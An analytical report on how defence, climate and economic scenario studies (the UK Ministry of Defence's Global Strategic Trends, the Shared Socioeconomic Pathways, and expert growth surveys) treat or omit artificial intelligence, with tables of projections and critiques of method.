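Suppose a group of attacking drones will reach a ship in twenty seconds, and an officer needs five seconds to approve each shot. The officer can approve at most four shots. If there are ten drones, the crew must either accept that some will get through or authorise the system in advance to fire at anything that matches a description. A human would remain in control under both arrangements, but under the second that person would approve a category of targets before anyone had seen them, instead of approving each shot.

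The Ministry attributes the risk of miscalculation to rising defence budgets, more nuclear-armed states and a blurred line between peace and war. It does not list interactions between automated systems as a cause, although the National Intelligence Council had warned three years earlier that military AI could cause unintended escalation.

In the UK defence scenarios, armed forces are expected to change gradually because equipment takes years to develop and money is short, though a major war can force much faster change. In Ukraine, for example, cheap drones had become central to the fighting on both sides within about two years of the 2022 invasion.

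The Ministry expects both non-state groups and governments to benefit from these technologies. Commercial products will give non-state groups new ways to attack far stronger opponents. AI could also narrow the gap between their intelligence capabilities and those of states, although the Ministry thinks the same advances could help defence forces. A cyberattack might one day do damage "of existential proportions", particularly if AI extends what attackers can do.

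The Ministry is more reassuring about biological weapons. It says crude ones may interest non-state groups, but expects the most sophisticated pathogens and techniques to remain limited to the most technologically capable actors. This is one of the chapter's more doubtful judgements, because the chapter also argues that AI and cheaper gene editing are lowering the barriers.

The Ministry cites research showing that since the Second World War, weaker sides fighting on home soil have often beaten major powers, and it expects this to continue despite new weapons. It also expects biased algorithms and cyberattacks to make battlefield information less trustworthy, even as the amount of it grows.

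The Ministry's chapter on conflict describes nothing more autonomous than a weapon that selects targets within limits set by its commander. Such a weapon would be an agent acting on delegated authority. The dangers in the chapter all come from hostile people who use machines, not from machines that pursue their own aims.

### Five routes to a world order

The scenarios grew out of a two-axis model that the Ministry developed for its 2018 edition. One axis runs from power held by states to power spread among companies, cities and other groups. The other runs from cooperation to competition. The four quadrants are multilateralism, multipolarity, a network of actors, and fragmentation.

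For 2024, the Ministry reasoned that the real world is always a mixture of the four and that the mixture changes over time, so it wrote five "pathways" in which shocks and political choices lead from the present to a different world order. Each has a short narrative, a list of signs to watch for and up to a page of analysis. The Ministry calls the pathways fictitious but plausible. It gives none of them a probability and does not explain why it chose these five.

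| Pathway | What happens | Who governs technology | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential threats drive a new multilateral accommodation | Climate disasters, a pandemic and other dangers push rivals to cooperate | States, through a global agreement | Absent |
| The current system endures in a multipolar world | A resurgent United States and its allies preserve existing institutions | Not specified | Absent |
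| Changing spheres of influence | China leads a Eurasian bloc that grows into a new order | China leads on standards | Absent |
| Competition and decoupling lead to conflict and a deglobalised world | Trade wars and rivalry end in a devastating regional war | Not specified | Absent |
| Incremental instability leads to a new networked order | States fail gradually, and companies, cities and criminal groups fill the gap | A network of companies | Absent |

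None of the five pathways mentions AI. Together they contain 41 warning signs, such as Russia winning the war in Ukraine or the European Union admitting new members. Three of these signs concern rules or standards for technology, and none concerns what AI can do. The eighth trend presumably continues at the same unspecified pace in every pathway.

The pathways differ in who makes the rules, and this could matter a great deal. For example, a global agreement might restrict autonomous weapons, while a network of companies might have no authority over armies. But the Ministry does not say how these differences would affect AI.

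Several pathways also omit AI where the Ministry's own chapters give reason to include it. The fourth ends in a major war with new weapons of mass effect but does not mention autonomous weapons. In the fifth, governments lose control because of financial crises, climate change and crime, but not because of the unemployment that the technology chapter identifies as a risk.

The first pathway's list of threats that might unite the world also omits AI. In November 2023, less than a year before publication, the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

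These omissions largely result from the choice of two political axes. The scenarios differ in who holds power and how those in power behave, while technology remains in the background. The National Intelligence Council's method had the same effect on Global Trends.

### Planning with the five scenarios

For a planner choosing between a crewed fleet for 2045 and a mainly uncrewed one, the five pathways offer a good test of whether Britain would have allies, open sea lanes and access to foreign components. They do not cover what would happen if autonomous navigation stopped improving, an opponent gained a five-year lead, or commanders stopped trusting uncrewed vessels after a serious accident.

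The uncrewed fleet might therefore pass all five tests while depending on a single unexamined assumption about AI. Planners commonly look for choices that work in every scenario, so the planner could mistake this result for a strength. If the level of AI is the same in every scenario, any choice suited to that level will look robust.

A planner could fix this by adding AI as a driver. Three states would be enough to start with: slow progress, fast progress everywhere, and fast progress in one country only. Combining these with the five pathways gives 15 cases, some of which the planner could discard as implausible. For instance, fast progress confined to the United States fits poorly with a world in which China sets the technical standards. The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, has published separate AI scenarios that could help define the states.

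Warning signs from different pathways can appear together, and the Ministry gives no rule for weighing them. In 2025, the United States raised tariffs sharply, which fits the trade wars of the fourth pathway, and began to leave the World Health Organization, which fits the American retreat in the third.

### From the 2018 edition to the 2025 defence review

The 2018 edition looked ahead to 2050. According to the later edition, many people then expected rivalry between states to stay below the level of armed conflict because economies were too interdependent for anyone to risk war. After the pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the UK Ministry of Defence considers a full-scale conflict with worldwide consequences plausible, and one of the five pathways includes a regional war with global effects.

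AI changed at least as much over those six years. The 2018 edition came out four years before ChatGPT, and the 2024 edition discusses language models, deepfakes and digital copies of dead actors. It also calls Google's chatbot Bard, a name Google had dropped months before publication. The 2024 edition updates the account of the technology but builds its new scenarios on the same two political axes.

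The UK Ministry of Defence reports that early findings from its *Global Strategic Trends* study contributed to the Integrated Review Refresh, the government's 2023 update of its foreign and defence policy. On the web page introducing the study, officials also promised that it would be "an important body of evidence" for the Strategic Defence Review, which a new government had recently announced.

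Despite that promise, the reviewers may not have relied on the study. Their report, published in June 2025, made greater use of autonomy and AI an immediate priority for Britain's forces. It proposed a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. A year earlier, the Ministry had described a gradual, much slower transition. The overlap between the two documents is weak evidence of influence, because the war in Ukraine could have led the reviewers to the same priorities. The Ministry also planned follow-up papers on what the trends mean for defence and expected to keep some of them classified, so outsiders can see only part of how it uses the study.

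## The climate research scenarios to 2100

To estimate future warming and the damage from it, climate researchers need assumptions about population, wealth and energy sources. Since the mid-2010s, most have taken these from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five accounts of how world society might develop to 2100. Unlike the British defence scenarios, the SSPs differ in how fast technology advances, but none of the five includes AI.

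### Five pathways on two axes

The climate researchers, who worked out their framework from 2011, started from outcomes, whereas a two-axis workshop normally starts from two drivers. Their axes are how hard it would be for a society to cut emissions and how hard to adapt to a changed climate. Groups of experts then asked what kind of society would end up in each of the four corners, and added a fifth society in the middle. Brian O'Neill and his colleagues published the finished narratives in 2017.

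SSP4 is a very unequal world. Adapting to climate change is hard because most people are poor and have little political influence, but cutting emissions is fairly easy because the rich high-tech economies can build low-carbon energy and the poor use little energy. In SSP5, people are wealthy and well educated, so they can adapt, but their economy runs on fossil fuels.

This approach guaranteed that the scenarios would differ in ways that matter for climate policy. It also gave the experts little reason to include a driver unless it affected one of the two difficulties, and in 2011 few people would have expected AI to affect either.

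Other specialists turned the narratives into numerical projections. Demographers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis projected population by age, sex and education. Education affects both population and income, because women with more schooling tend to have fewer children and educated workers produce more. Researchers in Colorado projected urbanisation, and three teams of economists projected income. The table uses the original projections. Its income figures come from the OECD's team and are in 2005 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

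| Pathway | Cutting emissions | Adapting | Population in 2100 | Urban share in 2100 | Income per person in 2100 | Average yearly growth from 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, Sustainability | Easier | Easier | 6.9 billion | 92% | $82,000 | 2.4% |
| SSP2, Middle of the Road | Moderate | Moderate | 9.0 billion | 80% | $60,000 | 2.0% |
| SSP3, Regional Rivalry | Hard | Hard | 12.6 billion | 60% | $22,000 | 0.9% |
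| SSP4, Inequality | Easier | Hard | 9.3 billion | 92% | $38,000 | 1.5% |
| SSP5, Fossil-fuelled Development | Hard | Easier | 7.4 billion | 92% | $140,000 | 3.0% |

The income figures rely on *convergence*, the idea that poor countries can grow faster than rich ones because they can copy methods that already exist. The economists set how fast countries catch up separately for each pathway. If a country closes 2% of the remaining gap every year, half the original gap is gone after about 35 years.

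Integrated assessment models, which link the economy, energy, land use and climate, then calculate emissions from these figures. The basic pathways leave out new climate policies and damage from climate change so that researchers can add either one and measure its effect.

### Why so many studies use them

A team estimating flood damage in Bangladesh and a team estimating the cost of a carbon tax in Germany can both assume SSP2, which lets a third team combine their results. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, reviewed thousands of such scenarios for its 2022 report. Other researchers have extended the pathways to cover governance, extreme poverty, gender inequality, migration and armed conflict.

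But all these studies share the same gaps. A thousand papers that assume SSP2 may agree about 2100, but none of them is independent evidence that SSP2 includes everything important.

Researchers updated the pathways' population and income figures in 2024, and the updated pathways underlie seven new emissions scenarios for the next generation of climate models (Hausfather 2026, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*). Four of the seven scenarios use SSP2, and the other three use SSP1, SSP3 and SSP5. None uses SSP4, in which a few high-tech economies progress rapidly and the rest progress little, although that is one obvious way AI could develop. The update raised SSP2's projected population in 2100 by about a billion and lowered income per person by 10–25% in most pathways. None of the changes Hausfather describes concerns AI.

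### Technology without AI

*Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Fan, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the narratives assume about technology and adds two rows on digital technology, shown here as the last two columns.

| Pathway | Technology development | Spread of technology | Digital transformation by 2050 | Digital divide between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
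| SSP1 | Rapid | Rapid | Medium to high | Medium to low |
| SSP2 | Medium, uneven | Slow | Medium to low | Medium to low |
| SSP3 | Slow | Slow | Low | High |
| SSP4 | Rapid in high-tech economies, slow elsewhere | Little reaches poorer people | Medium to low | High to medium |
| SSP5 | Rapid | Rapid | High | Low |

Most of the technology in the original narratives concerns energy. The only explicit mention of digitalisation is a remark about global institutions in SSP5, and Fan and colleagues call its absence elsewhere a "remarkable omission". On this report's scale, the role of AI in these narratives is "absent".

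If AI merely speeds up growth of the familiar kind, "rapid" development can include it without naming it, just as a growth forecast from 1980 did not have to name the internet. But Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways* that AI may do much more. They wrote that it has probably reached an inflection point, could affect every driver in the pathways, and could quickly make the existing scenarios obsolete.

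The point about every driver matters most because each pathway is a bundle of linked assumptions. More schooling leads to smaller families and more productive workers, which lead to higher incomes and faster urbanisation. If AI could do much of the work of educated people, a country with poor schools but good access to AI might grow quickly, while one that had invested in universities might find that its graduates earned less than expected. Remote work and automated services could also give people less reason to move to cities. Neither country would fit any of the five pathways, and adjusting one number, such as the growth rate, would not correct them. The argument is a good reason to study AI in the pathways, but it does not establish the size or direction of these effects, so it cannot show which figures should replace the present ones.

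Carlsen described three options in an article by Rylander (2024), *How will artificial intelligence influence climate science?* Researchers might give up on long-term social scenarios because the uncertainty is too great. They might replace the fixed set of five scenarios with a database of factors that they could combine as each study requires. Or they might use AI to help write the scenarios.

The database looks the most promising. Researchers studying data centres could vary their assumptions about AI, while those studying crop yields could leave AI out. Each study would then need its own consistency check, as in morphological analysis, and the results would lose some of the comparability that made the pathways popular. Giving up on long-run scenarios would also have a drawback, because governments would go on building dams and power stations for 2080 on assumptions that nobody had written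 down.

Carlsen explored the third option in a United Nations policy brief, *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development* (2024). He used the five pathways to compare a language model with an established mathematical measure of how much the scenarios in a set differ. A language model could certainly produce more variety than a small group of experts. But it has learned from the literature that left AI out, so someone would have to ask it for what that literature is missing.

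### Projecting digital transformation from past data

Fan and colleagues took a more conservative approach, keeping the five pathways as they are and working out how digital each would be. They measured digital transformation with the United Nations' E-Government Development Index, which combines telecommunications, education and online public services into a score between 0 and 1. Using data from 62 countries for 2003 to 2020, they fitted the equation

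$$D_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_1\,\text{GDP}_{it} + \beta_2\,\text{Pop}_{it} + \beta_3\,\text{R\&D}_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $D_{it}$ is the score of country $i$ in year $t$, GDP is income per person, Pop is population and R&D is research spending as a share of the economy. The constant $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever is peculiar to a country and does not change, such as its culture, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the error. The equation accounts for about 78% of the variation. When the team tested it on 2022, its errors were below 3%.

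To project future scores, the team put each pathway's population and income into the equation. The pathways contain no figures for research spending, so the team estimated it, mainly from income. Projected scores can exceed 1 (Sweden's rises from 0.94 in 2020 to 1.25 in 2050), and only comparisons between them mean much.

The pathways differ widely. In SSP3, 45% of the people in the 62 countries live in places with relatively low digital transformation in 2050, compared with about 5% in SSP5. In SSP2, western Europe reaches North America's 2020 level by 2025 and China's region reaches it by 2035, but sub-Saharan Africa does not until 2085. The date for sub-Saharan Africa may be optimistic, because the sample includes only two countries from the region, both richer than its average.

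"Low" means the bottom half of all the scores projected for 2020 to 2050, so a country in that group may still be far more digital than it is today. The five digital futures largely restate the pathways' growth figures, because income has the most influence on the projections. The fitted coefficient adds about 0.1 to a country's score for every extra $10,000 of income per person, so an extra $30,000 would by itself produce a rise as large as Sweden's.

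These projections cannot show what AI would do, as Fan and colleagues largely acknowledge. The coefficients are averages of how countries responded between 2003 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so the data include no observations of such technology. The error bands reflect uncertainty about the coefficients and assume that the same relationship continues. The successful test used 2022, only two years after the data ended. In the equation, income affects digital technology but not the reverse, so AI could not make any country richer, however good it became. A country could also top the index through broadband, schools and government websites without using AI.

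Fan and colleagues suggest exploring breakthroughs separately, through what-if scenarios within the existing pathways. They accept that AGI might disrupt society enough to require an entirely new set of pathways.

### Electricity for data centres

Data centres are a clear example of a past relationship that no longer holds. *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways* (Fan, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compares the growth of digital transformation with the growth of data centres' electricity use. Between 2010 and 2017, when equipment was becoming more efficient about as fast as demand rose, a 1% increase in digital transformation went with a 0.5% fall in electricity use on average. Between 2020 and 2024, it went with a 7.5% rise.

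Leaving regional differences aside, a 10% increase in digital transformation would cut electricity use by about 5% at the first rate and double it at the second. An analyst who calibrated a model in 2017 would have had excellent data and expected almost no growth.

The team used the two rates as lower and upper bounds. They relied on International Energy Agency projections up to 2030, which include the expected spread of AI, and then extrapolated from the digital scores in their earlier study. In SSP2, data centres use about 2,500 terawatt-hours in 2050, nine times as much as in 2020 and roughly 5% of the world's electricity. The study's headline range across the pathways, 1,800 to 5,000 terawatt-hours, understates the uncertainty, because the range for SSP2 alone is 770 to 4,300.

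In North America and Europe, the choice between the two historical rates matters more than the choice of pathway. This is a problem for climate research, which usually uses the five pathways to represent the main uncertainty about society. Existing models also make this problem harder to see by counting data centres as commercial buildings. Under SSP2, the team projects about 1,200 terawatt-hours for North American data centres in 2050, while a widely used model projects only 987 for all the region's commercial buildings, including data centres.

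The extrapolation is based on little data, since the two rates come from only six world regions. Fan and colleagues describe it as a way to construct scenarios and do not claim that it is statistical inference.

### An expert study of AI and emissions

In 2024, Koomey and his co-authors called for a standard set of AI-driven emissions scenarios (*Our Nature commentary on AI scenarios, out today*). *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* (2026), a preprint, is an early attempt. The project drew on 17 specialists from universities, technology companies, campaign groups and international organisations. Fifteen described the best and worst cases for AI and the climate in 2050 in interviews, and twelve took part in workshops and surveys. The researchers then fed low, middle and high estimates for ten inputs into an integrated assessment model.

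| Effect of AI | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's electricity use in 2030, as a share of all electricity used in 2024 | 1.7% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| AI's electricity use in 2040, on the same basis | 3.2% | 10.4% | 26.9% |
| Cost of renewable energy in 2040 | −1.7% | −16.3% | −40.2% |
| Efficiency of fossil fuel extraction in 2040 | +5.2% | +11.0% | +55.3% |
| Demand for passenger transport in 2040 | −16.3% | +21.8% | +80.7% |

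The low and high values are the 20th and 80th percentiles, so some estimates were more extreme. The researchers combined the estimates into four scenarios. In "AI Race", AI uses a great deal of electricity and makes renewables, fossil fuels and travel cheaper. "AI Flop" uses mostly the low values. "Climate-aligned AI" combines cheap clean energy with modest electricity use and less travel. In "Climate-misaligned AI", electricity use is heavy, travel increases and renewables become hardly any cheaper.

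Total carbon dioxide emissions up to 2040 range from 11% higher to 1.4% lower than in a world without these effects. By these experts' estimates, AI could considerably harm the climate by 2040, and even good policy would bring only a small net gain by then. Benefits that take decades, such as a new kind of power plant, would mostly come after 2040.

The experts also expected far more electricity use than Fan and colleagues did. Their middle estimate for AI alone in 2040, as calculated in the preprint's supplement, is about 3,200 terawatt-hours, which is more than the central SSP2 figure for all data centres in 2050. The gap between the two studies is a better measure of the uncertainty than either study's range. The twelve specialists were surveyed during an investment boom and may have projected it too far into the future, while Fan and colleagues may have been too cautious in letting the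 efficiency gains of the 2010s lower their central estimate.

Applications of digital technology may be a larger part of the problem than data centres. *Digitalisation and AI impacts on energy transitions and climate targets* (2026), a preprint by Wilson, Krey and colleagues, starts from SSP2 and compares digital technology that supports climate policy with digital technology that undermines it. The risks from applications in transport and buildings are about five times those from data centres and other infrastructure. Cars are the largest single contributor, because cheap and convenient ride-hailing can draw people away from public transport. The uncertainty about digital technology is about as large as all the differences in population, economy and technology that climate pathways already quantify.

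In all this work, AI is a tool that people use to drive more, use less heating or drill faster. No scenario involves an AI system acting on its own.

### Growth and research

The expert study does not include economic growth among its ten inputs. Wilson and colleagues point out that economists have estimated AI's effect on growth without working out the resulting emissions. They add that nobody has yet reconciled those estimates with detailed energy models. Growth could matter more than anything in the table above, since a richer world would normally buy more of everything.

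Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) did include growth in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, but they used DICE, a simpler model of the climate and the economy, instead of the SSPs. In their model, growth in income per person slows to 1.8% a year by 2100 without AI, settles at 2.1% if AI resembles earlier computing, and reaches 4.1% if it resembles an industrial revolution.

| With weak climate policy | No AI | AI like earlier computing | AI like an industrial revolution |
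|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming by 2100 | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |

In the first case, the larger economy adds more to emissions than computing does. To cancel out the extra emissions, AI would have to reduce the carbon released per unit of output by about 28% in the first case and 90% in the second. In the model's fast case, climate costs offset around a quarter of AI's economic gains, but a well-chosen carbon tax cuts that share to about 1%.

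These growth rates are assumptions chosen to bracket the published estimates. Emissions in the fast case are twice the 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that the new high scenario for climate models reaches in 2100, but AI accounts for only part of the difference, because DICE exceeds 55 billion tonnes even without AI.

*Faster research* is still mostly missing. In the expert study, AI can make renewables up to 40% cheaper by 2040, which may partly reflect quicker discoveries. The energy studies do not model how AI might speed up research on batteries, medicine or AI itself, or how each advance might speed up the next. Better medicine alone would change the population figures that every pathway starts from.

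### Growth without disruptions

In 2019, Halvard Buhaug and Jonas Vestby of the Peace Research Institute Oslo criticised the growth figures for a different reason. They argued that in all five pathways, poor countries grow steadily and catch up with rich ones, without the wars, coups and financial crises that have held many of them back. Even in SSP3, a world of hostile nations, average income more than doubles by 2100.

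The figures are long-run averages, and nobody can say which year a war will start, but a smooth path still has to include a deduction for bad years because disruptions do not cancel out. A country that grew 4% a year for 75 peaceful years would end up about 19 times as rich. If it spent one year in five at war and its economy shrank by 5% in each of those years, it would be only five times as rich. Buhaug and Vestby had good grounds for thinking that the poorest countries' paths did not include a large enough deduction.

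Later researchers have projected the risk of armed conflict along the pathways. Their work does not change the original growth figures, so a country can have a high risk of war in one dataset and uninterrupted growth in another. The objection also applies to the digital projections. If poor countries grow more slowly than the pathways assume, the digital divide will be wider than Fan and colleagues found, particularly in the optimistic pathways. AI might interrupt convergence by taking over the factory and call-centre work through which several poor countries have caught up.

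### Growth faster than history

Ivo Welch, a finance economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in a 2024 working paper that the pathways are implausible by historical standards. The growth figures partly support this objection. World income per person grew by slightly over 2% a year between 1950 and 2010, an exceptionally good period. SSP2 continues at about that pace for 90 years, and SSP5 requires 3%. Growth in SSP3 and SSP4 is well below 2%, so the objection applies mainly to the richer pathways.

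The 2024 update partly met it. Cutting income in 2100 by 10–25% lowers average annual growth by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, which leaves SSP5 well above the historical rate. *Energy and socioeconomic system transformation through a decade of IPCC-assessed scenarios* attributes part of an earlier fall in projected emissions, between two rounds of IPCC reports, to lower growth expectations.

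Welch's objection conflicts with the demand to include transformative AI. If 3% growth is implausible because it has never lasted, the 4.1% that Ye and colleagues consider is more so, and a reviewer applying his test would reject the scenario that Carlsen and colleagues most want researchers to examine. An advocate of AI scenarios can answer that in 1750 the same test would have wrongly ruled out sustained growth of 2%, which was also unprecedented. History can therefore mislead, though it rarely has. Probabilities would help, and some economists have asked experts for them, but the pathways have none. A sensible compromise is to keep growth close to the historical record in the main pathways and treat an AI boom as a separate, clearly labelled case.

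The scenario community usually replies to such criticism that the pathways are not predictions. They are meant to cover a wide range of conditions, and the developers of the new climate scenarios assign no likelihoods and accept that the real future may lie outside the set. This answers anyone who treats SSP5 as a forecast. It is a weaker reply to Welch, because the developers do claim that each scenario is plausible, and they have revised such a judgment in response to evidence, dropping the old highest emissions scenario after cheap renewables and new climate policies made it implausible.

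The continuing revision of the SSPs could bring in AI, and Wilson and colleagues see it as an immediate opportunity to represent digital technology explicitly. Any such change will probably come too late for the next IPCC assessment, because modelling groups began running the new scenarios in spring 2026 and a new set appears only every six or seven years.

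## Expert forecasts of long-run economic growth

The climate pathways have no probabilities, but economists can estimate probabilities for future growth by asking experts for percentiles. An expert whose 10th percentile is 1% a year and whose 90th is 3% sees a one-in-ten chance of growth below 1% and the same chance of growth above 3%. The organisers then combine the experts' answers into a single distribution, which can depend as much on how they combine the answers and what they ask about technology as on which experts they ask.

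### The 2018 survey of growth to 2100

Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, compared an expert survey with a statistical method. Their main estimate was that world income per person would grow by a median of 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the distribution follows a bell curve, growth has about a two-in-three chance of being between 1.0% and 3.2%. Over 90 years, the lower rate would multiply income per person by 2.4 and the higher rate by 17. On the same assumption, growth has about a one-in-three chance of falling outside the five climate pathways' range of 0.9% to 3.0%.

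*Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, 2015) is a set of slides on the project's interim results. Each expert gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of average growth for the world and its major regions, and rated their own expertise. The team supplied charts of growth from 1900 to 2000. Eleven experts had answered when the slides were written, and Christensen fitted a bell curve to each one's percentiles.

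The experts' forecasts differed greatly. One expert's curve was centred on 0.6% growth and another's on 4.3%. A third expert was almost certain that growth would average between 2.0% and 2.7% over the 90 years.

Christensen combined the answers by averaging the experts' 10th percentiles, then their 25th percentiles and so on, and fitting a curve to the averages, which hides disagreement. If one expert is certain of 1% growth and another is certain of 3%, averaging their percentiles gives a certain forecast of 2%, which both experts reject, while averaging their probabilities gives 1% and 3% a 50% chance each. In the interim data, averaging percentiles gave a standard deviation of 1.15 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities from the 11 fitted curves would have given about 1.6. There is some evidence that averaging percentiles makes forecasts more accurate, so the choice is defensible,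 but readers who want to know how far the experts disagree need the wider figure.

The statistical comparison used long-run movements in past growth. In *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction*, Müller and Watson (2016) had developed a method for predicting average growth over 10 to 75 years. Unlike a simple extrapolation of the average, it allows the underlying growth rate to drift. Christensen and colleagues found that both the survey and the statistical comparison implied much more uncertainty than studies of climate damage usually assumed.

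The two methods are not fully independent, because the experts had the historical record available. In principle, experts can also allow for something the record does not contain, such as AI that does research. But the survey asked only for growth rates, and no answer depends explicitly on AI, so nobody can tell whether the expert who answered 4.3% was thinking of machines, education or better government.

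### The Resources for the Future projections to 2300

Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, extended the horizon to 2300 because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. It wanted better estimates of the social cost of carbon, which Brookings' *The social cost of carbon* defines as the economic damage from emitting one additional ton of carbon dioxide. American agencies use this figure to value the benefits of cutting emissions. Greenstone (2021), commenting on the projections, noted that by 2017 agencies had used it in analyzing more than eighty regulations, with gross benefits of over a trillion dollars.

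Growth affects the estimate in several ways. A larger economy usually emits more and has more to lose, but its people are also richer, so a dollar of damage hurts them less. Economists often represent this last effect with the discount rate

$$r = \rho + \eta g$$

where $g$ is growth in income per person, $\rho$ is how much less people value the future simply because it is later, and $\eta$ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Suppose that $\rho$ is 0.2% and $\eta$ is 1.25. Damage of $1,000 a century from now would count as about $237 today if growth averaged 1%, but only about $21 if it averaged 3%. A single growth path would conceal this sensitivity, which is why Rennert and colleagues wanted probabilities.

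*The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) names the ten economists who took part in the growth survey in 2019 and 2020, including Daron Acemoglu, Erik Brynjolfsson, Robert Gordon and Chad Jones. Each interview took about two hours. After four practice questions, the experts gave the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for 11 quantities whose true values the organisers knew, such as China's average growth from 1980 to 2017 and the cost of starting a business in poor countries. They then gave five percentiles, from the 1st to the 99th, for income per person in the OECD's mostly rich member countries in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300.

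The organisers used the 11 test questions to weight the experts, a procedure known as the Classical Model. It scores each expert $e$ on accuracy $C_e$ and informativeness $I_e$. Accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Informativeness is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. The weight is

$$w_e = \frac{C_e I_e}{\sum_k C_k I_k}$$

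where the sum covers everyone whose accuracy is above 0.05, and anyone below that gets no weight. One economist had opted out of the test, and six of the other nine passed it. The best scored 0.706 for accuracy and 0.673 for informativeness, a product of 0.475. The six products add up to 1.586, so this economist's forecasts received 30% of the weight. The expert with the widest ranges received 3%.

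This was a good panel by the standards of such studies. In 49 earlier studies, three quarters of the 530 experts would have failed the accuracy threshold. Leaving out any one expert made little difference to the weighted result. But weighting all nine equally would have been almost as accurate on the test questions, and the main benefit of the weights was narrower ranges.

It is much less clear whether those narrower ranges should be trusted for 2300, because the test questions, like Dalkey's almanac questions, have known answers.

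The weighted panel gave a 1% chance that growth to 2300 would average less than −0.6% a year and a 1% chance that it would exceed 4.4%. Over 280 years, income per person would fall to less than a fifth of today's level at the lower rate and rise to about 170,000 times today's level at the higher rate.

The projections also draw on a statistical model by Müller, Stock and Watson, who found that even a century of data on many countries leaves very wide uncertainty about the next hundred years. The model's most extreme growth paths went beyond anything in the historical record, so Rennert and colleagues capped them. For each length of time, they set the limits at either the historical extremes or the panel's own (−0.88% and 5.1% a year), whichever allowed the wider range. The highest 50-year growth rate in the historical record, for example, is Equatorial Guinea's 7.0% a year from 1958 to 2008.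 The caps changed less than 1% of the values at each end.

Such a small adjustment makes little difference to ordinary estimates of climate damage, but it rules out a technological break that raises growth to 20% or 30% a year for several decades, regardless of how likely people think it is.

The interviewers asked each economist to describe futures that could produce the extreme incomes, and to pick the main drivers from a list or add their own. They later asked how the answers would change without damage from climate change. They asked no equivalent question about AI, so although some of the economists may have allowed for it, users of the forecasts cannot remove or increase its effect. Acemoglu, a member of the panel, later commented in a Kent Clark Center poll, *AI and growth*, that applications able to raise productivity enough to affect growth substantially "aren't around yet", and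 that organisations would take time to adopt them.

The Environmental Protection Agency used the Resources for the Future projections in 2023 to estimate the social cost of carbon at about $190 a tonne, compared with the government's interim figure of $51. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group that set the official figure and withdrew its estimates.

### The 2026 study of AI and the US economy

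Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked about AI directly. The study, led by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute, ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It reports most results for four groups:

- 69 economists
- 52 AI experts, of whom 27 worked in industry and 25 in policy
- 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of very accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments
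- 401 members of the public

The survey took eight hours on average. The team contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 121 took part. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, calls the 69 economists who took part "leading economists", but only two came from the category of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. The economists who answered were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. The team reweighted their answers by experience and continent, but the results changed little.

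Respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios describing AI in 2030. In the *slow* scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the *moderate* one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the *rapid* one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and can write a book and negotiate a contract for it. A system counted only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios described what AI can do, so respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly firms would adopt it.

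AI is a tool in the slow scenario and acts on delegated authority in the rapid one. Only a few respondents mention AI acting independently, and they do so in comments about existential risk.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% probability, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters leaned slightly more towards slow progress, with 45.0% for slow and 12.6% for rapid, while the public gave 40.8% to slow and 18.1% to rapid. AI experts put 62% on moderate or rapid progress combined, almost the same as the economists' 61%.

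Each group then made an overall forecast of the economy, based on everything it thought likely to happen, and a separate forecast for each of the three scenarios. Each table cell gives the median overall forecast, followed by the median assuming rapid AI progress. Growth is the average yearly increase in total output over the preceding five years. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and wealth is the share owned by the richest tenth of households.

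| Group | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 | Wealth, 2030 | Wealth, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 61.0% / 59.1% | 58.3% / 55.0% | 73.2% / 75.0% | 75.0% / 80.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 61.1% / 60.0% | 60.0% / 54.0% | 72.9% / 75.0% | 75.0% / 80.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 62.0% / 59.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% | 72.1% / 74.4% | 74.5% / 75.0% |
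| Public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 62.0% / 60.6% | 60.0% / 57.7% | 72.0% / 75.0% | 75.0% / 80.0% |

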